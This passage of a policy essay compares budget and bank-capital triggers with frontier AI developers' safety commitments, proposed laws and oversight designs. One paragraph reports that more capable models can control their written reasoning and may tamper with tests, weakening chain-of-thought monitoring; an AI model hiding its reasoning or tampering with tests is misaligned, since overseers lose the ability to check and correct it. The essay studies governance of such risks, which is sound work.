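Unlike the central banks, which chose numbers that would leave them free to act, Congress chose numbers meant to bind itself. In 1985, with the federal deficit at 5.1 percent of GDP, it passed the law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, after three senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes how it worked. The deficit had to shrink every year until it reached zero in 1991. If officials projected in August that the deficit would exceed the year's target (by more than $10 billion, in most years), the president had to cancel enough spending to remove the excess. The law called this a sequester.

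Half the cuts would come from defense and half from other programs, with every program in each half cut by the same percentage. Social Security, Medicaid and several other programs were exempt, so the rest would lose more. Congress could suspend the targets in a recession, and they did not apply in wartime. Gramm later said the law was meant to force Congress and the president to compromise by threatening cuts that its sponsors never wanted to happen.

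In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism because it let the Comptroller General, an official of Congress, dictate to the president. Congress repaired it in September 1987 by giving the final estimate to the president's budget office, and moved the targets in the same law.

| Fiscal year | Deficit target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Deficit target set in 1987 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
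| 1986 | 171.9 | |
| 1987 | 144 | |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | | 28 |
| 1993 | | 0 |

President Reagan signed the new deficit targets on 29 September 1987, two days before the 1988 fiscal year began. They raised the deficit allowed for that year by $36 billion and put off the hardest reductions until after the next presidential election.

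The law also rewarded timing tricks. To determine the cuts, officials measured the deficit from a single set of August estimates, updated only for new legislation. The government could bring the deficit closer to the target by delaying a payment past the year being measured, or by selling an asset and counting the proceeds, without changing what it would spend or collect in the long run.

By October 1990, the budget office projected a 1991 deficit of $147.3 billion, against a target of $64 billion. The excess was $83.3 billion, so the law required cuts of about $41.7 billion each to defense and other programs. That meant cutting 34.7 percent from the defense programs it covered and 31.6 percent from the others. Congress and President George H.W. Bush instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, and rewrote the rule.

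The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 replaced the old deficit targets, which depended partly on the economy, with limits on Congress's own decisions. It capped the spending that Congress votes on each year and required Congress to offset any new law that cut taxes or raised spending on benefits. A recession could widen the deficit without triggering cuts, provided Congress had passed nothing to make it worse. Congress extended these rules in 1993 and 1997. In December 2002, when they were about to force cuts, it reset the running total of new laws' costs to zero.

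### Prompt corrective action

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, thought bank supervisors had too much freedom in the 1980s. Its *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) put the losses to the deposit insurance funds, which repay customers when a bank fails, at more than $125 billion. Its *Bank Supervision* (1991) looked at 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks, and in about half the cases neither the banks' capital nor the underlying problems improved. GAO concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases, and called for "tripwires" that would require them to.

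Congress adopted a version of this the same year. A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before the insurance fund has to. The law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, sorts banks into five tiers by capital and lists what must happen in each. The figures below are those in force in 2011. Supervisors also used other ratios, and failing any one could put a bank in a lower tier.

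| Tier | Capital as a share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5 percent or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4 percent or more | No dividend that would push the bank below this tier |
| Undercapitalized | Less than 4 percent | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Less than 3 percent | The supervisor must take at least one stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
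| Critically undercapitalized | 2 percent or less, on a stricter measure | The supervisor must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The supervisor can depart from the 90-day rule only if it explains in writing why another action would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. The exception lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the tier, the supervisor must close it unless the bank meets strict conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail. When a failure causes the fund a large loss, an inspector general must report on how the supervisor handled the bank.

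The economy was strong for most of the next 15 years, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, so the financial crisis was the first hard test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the bottom three tiers between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure caused the fund a loss. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had closed or merged at little or no loss to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. The fund's losses on the 270 failed banks were about the same share of assets as its losses on the 25 banks that failed without passing through the tiers.

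GAO's main explanation was that a bank's recorded capital falls only after the bank is already in trouble. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $95 million, so its capital is $5 million. Some of its loans have gone bad and its assets are worth only $90 million, but it has not yet recorded the loss, so on paper it is well capitalized. When it writes off the first $4 million, its capital drops to about 1 percent of assets and the 90-day clock starts. Even if the supervisor closed the bank that day, the deposit insurance fund would lose $5 million.

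Supervisors often knew a bank was in trouble before its capital fell. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for more than a year on average. The law let supervisors act before capital fell, but in many cases they took no formal action until days before a bank reached the lower tiers or failed. A joint review by the banking agencies' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that supervisors had applied the rule appropriately, but that its dependence on capital limited what it could do. Supervisors mostly did what the law required once capital fell to the set level, but were much less reliable when the law left the timing to them.

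Nothing has replaced the rule. GAO recommended adding triggers based on other warning signs, and repeated the advice after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, but Congress had not acted on it as of February 2026. The two failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. Supervisors had identified problems at the banks as early as 2018. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Fed's procedures for moving from a warning to a formal order often had no measurable criteria.

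### Why the numbers failed, and why one rule lasted

Three of the four rules changed just as they were about to matter, though the changes were not equally suspicious. Both central banks dropped their numerical thresholds to keep rates low for longer than the thresholds required, so anyone who had relied on the original promise got at least what it offered. Congress moved its targets to escape cuts it had promised to accept. A useful test of a late revision is whether the people who relied on the old rule are better or worse off under the new one. By that test, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite resembles the 1987 budget law more than it resembles Yellen's change, although Anthropic, too, said its old thresholds had turned out to be poor guides.

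The figures were distorted most where the people bound by the rule could influence them. The Fed and the Bank of England do not compile unemployment statistics, and nobody had much to gain by distorting them. Congress and the president controlled the timing of payments and asset sales. Banks are in between, because they report their own capital and initially decide when to admit that a loan has gone bad, but examiners visit and check. A developer that runs its own evaluations is closer to Congress, even without considering the pressure on its evaluators.

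The bank rule, prompt corrective action, has lasted 35 years, while the Fed's threshold lasted 15 months, the Bank of England's six months, and the original deficit targets less than two years. The most obvious difference is that the bank rule was written by one group, is enforced by another and hurts a third. Congress does not lose money when a supervisor closes a bank, and the bank cannot amend the law.

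The rule may have lasted for other reasons. It usually affects small banks, a few at a time, and none of them has the influence to change a federal statute. Its exceptions are narrow enough to discourage casual use without making the rule unbearable, much as the formal model of an escape clause implies they should be. It may also have lasted partly because it acts late and so seldom affects a bank that could still recover. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

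### The case that the rules worked

The three short-lived rules were not complete failures. Yellen thought the Fed's thresholds had helped markets understand its plans. Mark Carney, the Bank of England's governor, said the first phase of guidance had given businesses confidence that rates would not rise too soon, according to International Business Times. Both were defending their own policies, but forecasts from January 2014 offer some independent support. The forecasters who brought forward their date for 7 percent unemployment left their date for the first rate rise unchanged, so they had understood that the number was not a trigger. Investors were less sure, and moved their expected date for the rise a few months earlier.

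The first automatic budget cuts, in 1986, went ahead as the law required. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, lawmakers accepted them largely because they knew the size of the cuts when they passed the law. The deficit was still about $221 billion that year, far above the target. It fell below 3 percent of GDP by 1989, though this was partly due to economic growth. In 1990, the threat of cuts of a third produced the kind of compromise that Gramm said he had wanted. Defenses of the law at the time, such as the Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, argued that earlier tax increases had paid for more spending and that the law had changed this.

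The bank rule may also have done more good than GAO's figures suggest. Supervisors told GAO that it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The count of 569 banks that fell through the tiers leaves out the rule's successes, the banks that raised money to stay above 4 percent. The comparison with the 25 other failures is weak because those were generally larger banks, some of which collapsed from a sudden shortage of cash. Nobody knows what the losses would have been if supervisors had kept the discretion they had in the 1980s.

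A number can therefore be useful for a year or two even if it is later abandoned, as Anthropic's early thresholds were useful for its work on filters.

### How far this carries over to AI

The measurement problem is worse for AI. In August 2013 the Bank of England knew the current unemployment rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point, and was wrong only about how fast it would fall. METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's speedup had a range too wide to establish even the current value. The unemployment rate also kept the same meaning as it fell, unlike scores on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered.

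Capability measures can lag behind actual capabilities, just as bank capital lags behind a bank's condition. Anthropic tried to allow for this with a sixfold buffer, which it later abandoned. Bank supervisors could use decades of bank failures to work out which warning signs come first. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and nobody wants to learn the warning signs of a catastrophe by letting many of them happen.

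The comparison with central banks also fails because their thresholds marked when they might stop a policy they already thought was right, so reaching one early did not press them to do anything painful. A developer whose model reaches a threshold two and a half years ahead of forecast may have to stop work that earns it money, without the safeguards it had expected to have by the time the threshold was reached. Its position is more like that of Congress in October 1990, except that Congress could replace the cuts with another way of reducing the deficit, while a developer may have no other way to make its model safe in time.

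The most important difference is that the damage from a late trigger is easier to repair in monetary policy, budgeting and banking than in AI. The Fed can raise rates faster if it has waited too long, and Congress can cut next year what it failed to cut this year. The deposit insurance fund had a deficit of $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, but insured depositors still got their money, and later payments by the surviving banks refilled the fund. Money can't reverse the theft of model weights, so a late trigger could be useless for AI, not just expensive as it was in banking. The case for setting the number early is therefore stronger for AI.

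American frontier AI laws also lack the bank rule's main advantage, because none requires an official to act when a model reaches a particular level. A legislature could create such a duty, but it would have to choose a measure, and a poor choice can persist, as the capital rule shows. GAO began pointing out in the 1990s that a bank's capital falls too late to be a good trigger, and Congress has still not changed it.

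## Commitments that bind in part

The bank capital rule requires an official to act when a bank's capital falls too low. No frontier developer has accepted anything so strict, but several have accepted or proposed commitments that settle one part of a decision and leave the rest open. In the last column of the table, "rivals" means the argument that competitors would not stop, "threshold" means the argument that nobody can yet write the right threshold, and "distortion" means the argument that heavy consequences bias the test.

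| Design | What it fixes | What stays open | Who judges | What a breach costs | Argument it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular risk reports | When a report is due | Whether to go ahead | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | A visible gap | Threshold, distortion |
| Board approval when marginal risk is the excuse | Who has to sign | What counts as a good excuse | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trouble inside the company | None; it lets the company continue because of rivals |
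| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders' access | What follows from their findings | The evaluators | A bad report | Distortion |
| Public goals | A task, often with a date | The company may edit the goal | The company | A public miss | Threshold, distortion |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The number of days | Which models and which work it covers | Anthropic | No stated penalty | Threshold, distortion |
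| Shared capability limit | A value on a common measure | What would lift the limit | Nobody yet | No stated penalty | Rivals, if all join |
| Law with power to block models | Duties and an agency | The thresholds | The agency | A halted model, legal penalties | Rivals at home, distortion |
| Government test without power to block | A test and a deadline | Whether to release | Government testers | Mostly lawsuits after harm | Threshold, distortion |
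| White House Accord | Dates for safety teams, auditors and standards | Most of the substance | Outside auditors | The administration's displeasure | Rivals, weakly |

### Reports, signatures and outsiders

Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not anyone can define a dangerous model. When it releases a new model, it has to explain what has changed since the last report. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so after realizing that the report needs updating.

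But the findings don't block releases, and Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected that version 3.0 has no step between finishing a model and releasing it. He also thought six months was a long time when new models appear every two months. An outside reviewer who starts work when the report comes out could be judging a model that already has two or three successors.

A report can also be uninformative. In his review of Amodei's November essay, thezvi doubted that anyone could define requirements for a risk report that a company couldn't game. He included Anthropic, which writes one framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Still, he values the existing reports because they often reveal embarrassing facts about the companies. This is some evidence that reports work when companies write them in good faith, but a binding commitment is supposed to work even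 without good faith.

Outside review helps if readers know what the reviewer saw. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, and it listed material the company had provided, including answers to more than two dozen questions. The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let the reviewers disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether their findings depended on what was cut. They published a table of the important evidence that they could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the withheld evidence, but they know roughly how much there is.

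Requiring board approval changes who has to agree, but not what they would lose by refusing. Directors who fear a rival's lead as much as the chief executive does will probably approve. However, the requirement makes managers write down their comparison with competitors before they ask, which gives a doubtful director specific claims to challenge.

Embedded evaluators would check a company's safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models, Amodei wrote in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. They would also track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing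 power.

That access would let outsiders verify a pause, which they can't do now. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its delayed training run or will see the run begin. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement is legally risky. An evaluator who could see how Anthropic allocates its computing power would not need to infer the delay from the prospectus.

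Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors there sometimes work alongside employees. But bank supervisors have often known that a bank was in trouble long before they took formal action. They also work for the government, whereas an AI company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily.

By the end of November, thezvi thought the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. The heavy cuts to METR's November study don't settle whether that is true, since Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said the study began well before the embedded program and was separate from it. But the embedded program will involve the same secrets.

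Evaluators may also go easy on a company that can replace them. The Decoder reports that the federal law Anthropic proposed in June would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and would rate and assign them so that companies could not choose the most lenient. Anthropic itself invited METR to do the November study, so its voluntary reviews lack that protection.

### Goals with a date

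Anthropic's safety roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company may change it at any time, though it has committed to avoid making the goals less ambitious. Each goal describes the company's own work, so checking whether it has been met doesn't require judging how dangerous a model is. The consequences of missing a goal are also so minor that the company has little reason to misreport the result.

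Its known successes by late 2026 were two modest goals met in April and the automated attack system, finished in October three months early. How impressive this is depends on how hard the goals were, and a perfect record may just reflect cautious ones. A company that sets only goals it is 90 percent sure of reaching will meet all of any three 73 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a company that sets goals at even odds.

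Anthropic could make the grades more useful by publishing its odds of meeting each goal, as it roughly did when it called itself moderately confident about the attack system. Outsiders could then check whether it met about 60 percent of the goals it rated at 60 percent, and a missed goal would look less like a broken promise. Outsiders would also need every old version of the roadmap, since a company can avoid missing a goal by editing it before the deadline.

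Version 3.0 lacks one useful goal, the old promise to stay able to pause. thezvi complains that the new version dropped the mechanisms for this, and fears that the company won't be ready if it ever wants to pause. He wants the company to make a hard commitment to keep that ability. Such a commitment needs no threshold and wouldn't let rivals get ahead, because it doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

### Fourteen days and ninety

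Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and alignment work can start at once. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he admits that Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one he proposes, and presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

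The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. If each model has to wait before it helps build the next, the cycle can repeat at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait and four times with a 90-day wait. If each cycle made research 10 percent faster, research could become about 12 times as fast over a year with the 14-day wait, but only 1.8 times as fast with the 60-day wait and 1.5 times with the 90-day wait.

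Nobody can train a frontier model every two weeks today, so the 14-day rule barely slows the loop. It would start to matter if AI shortened the training cycle to a few weeks, when a slowdown would be most useful. Even then, it would limit how often new models are trained but not how much each one improves on the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called even the legal waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He thinks nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

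Someone also has to decide which models and which work the rule covers. Under Amodei's legal version, the wait would apply only to a significantly more capable model. A developer could train ten models, each 3 percent better than the last, and improve by 34 percent overall without ever waiting. Covering every large new model would close that gap but would cause some unnecessary waits.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that Amodei mentions no one who checks the 14 days or publishes a log of which jobs used the new model.

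Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw the same line for a different rule, a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that would actually slow progress, that companies could not evade by relabeling their work, and that experts would mostly apply the same way. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they exclude activities that use very little computing power. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but then the company could not use the time gained by slowing down for safety work. Embedded evaluators could apply a definition like theirs to Anthropic's logs.

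A developer can accept a 14-day wait on its own. As Freedom Bunker points out, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a large share of any American developer's lead over the others, so no developer is likely to adopt it alone.

### A limit that developers share

Developers could make burdensome commitments together. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits on perplexity and other measurements. He suggested that one possible milestone for going past the first limit could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works). But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

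Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left the same gaps in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and those limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They say the criteria for the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman conceded that applying the standards would take judgment, but they did not specify a number, an enforcer or a law.

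They complained that they had made the decision about OpenAI's September pause without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Better information could reduce that problem even without enforcement, at least among developers who only want reassurance. Microsoft soon provided some, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. thezvi had thought securities law would probably keep Anthropic silent until 14 December, when restrictions following its share sale were due to end.

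Kaplan objected to pretraining loss as the measure, but not to the aim. He also conceded, according to IT之家, that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. The milestone OpenAI prefers for the first threshold may therefore get harder to reach as models approach it. Kaplan still thinks developers can catch specific misbehavior, such as tampering with a test, if they strengthen their monitors as the models grow.

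Enforcement is the weak point of Pachocki's plan, which Kaplan describes as one that labs could adopt individually. A limit adopted that way would be another revisable policy, and a developer could abandon it on the day a rival crossed the same limit. A joint agreement would be firmer, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, since cartels use them to keep prices high. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

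Not everyone believes that developers need an antitrust exemption to hold safety talks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse and propose a way to structure the talks until Washington provides leadership. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the labs to police themselves without a cartel.

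The obstacle depends on what the companies want to do together. Publishing figures on pretraining does not commit a company to anything, and three companies published theirs within two weeks. Promising one another not to train any model below a loss of 0.70 would be an agreement to limit a product, however good the motive. If a government agency set the same limit, developers would not need to agree among themselves, and the limit would have an enforcer.

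### Rules for everybody

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had first supported transparency laws rather than detailed rules because the form of the risks was still unclear, and premature rules might have missed them. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, third parties would test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed.

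In Amodei's November essay, this became five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess alignment, monitoring and security before it trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and regulators could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
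- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** This is the wait of 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting them, even if no disaster was imminent.

The last principle would create a legally binding capability trigger, which is much more than Anthropic has accepted for itself. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. If nobody yet knows the right ones, he would have an agency set them and revise them later.

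Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party in front of it, which would usually be a developer. American administrative law offers some protection, because an agency that changes a binding rule generally has to invite public comment and give reasons. This slows revision, but it would prevent a developer from quietly getting a threshold moved a week before reaching it.

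A law addresses the argument about domestic rivals because it binds every American frontier developer at once, so none gains on the others if all have to wait 90 days. The argument about foreign rivals remains, because Congress cannot send inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. If the lead is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, a single 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of it, and repeated delays could add up.

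Diario TI reports that Amodei would therefore combine the rules with export controls on chips and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centers. These restrictions might preserve the lead that a slowdown would use up, but they would not make Chinese developers more careful. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless suggests that starting in the US may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

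Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than Amodei's essays. In October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said that the company would revise the part about state law, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to. He named no bill or sponsor, so it is unclear which version the company will push for.

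In June, OpenAI proposed a weaker requirement, a federal framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate a frontier model before release. But Khan found that CAISI could not block the release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five developers each released a model every two months and CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year, 20 of the year's 30 models would be released without a completed evaluation, and the framework would allow it.

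Even so, the gate could have some effect, because OpenAI also proposed that developers remain liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption. A company that released a model despite a bad evaluation might have trouble persuading a court that it took reasonable care. Khan points out that OpenAI stated the liability proposal only as a principle, and that someone would have to turn it into a workable legal standard before it could deter anyone.

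The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary but already in effect. The companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards are set. Amodei wrote that the Accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but not a law, and the consequences will depend on whether the president cares.

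### Too loose and too heavy

Critics who think these designs bind too little object that they lack consequences. thezvi notes that major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring both would change little unless somebody could act on a bad result. According to his post on perplexity, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". That statement fairly describes a proposal for legislation, but it also shows how little the call committed the company to.

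Westover and Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, go further and argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one by one could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Developers make the same argument about thresholds, but if the tests are too poor for a company to bind itself, they may also be too poor for an agency to clear a model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would avoid the problem by banning superintelligent AI.

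Other critics fear the opposite. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker also reports his objection that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei had partly addressed this in June, when he asked for safeguards against political favoritism and for the power to block models to be limited to four risks. His November principle on pacing would give officials more discretion, because it covers models that pose no imminent danger.

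Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller ones, often by exempting companies below some level of revenue or training cost. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden, according to Lawfare. Their worry makes sense for a company about to outgrow its exemption. If audits, evaluators and reports cost $50 million a year, they would take up 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales and 10 percent at one with $500 million.

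The dispute over training-compute thresholds shows how hard it is to spare newcomers without also missing frontier models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a partisan site, objects that Anthropic's draft legislation defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, when current ones use about 10^27. A threshold that low would catch smaller companies, but the higher one in California's SB 53 already misses some of Anthropic's frontier models.

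Both sets of critics can be right, because a duty to test and report may be a small burden for a trillion-dollar company and still keep a newcomer out of the market. Much depends on who pays for the testing. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. If the government also paid for them, newcomers would not have to, and assessors would not depend on developers for business.
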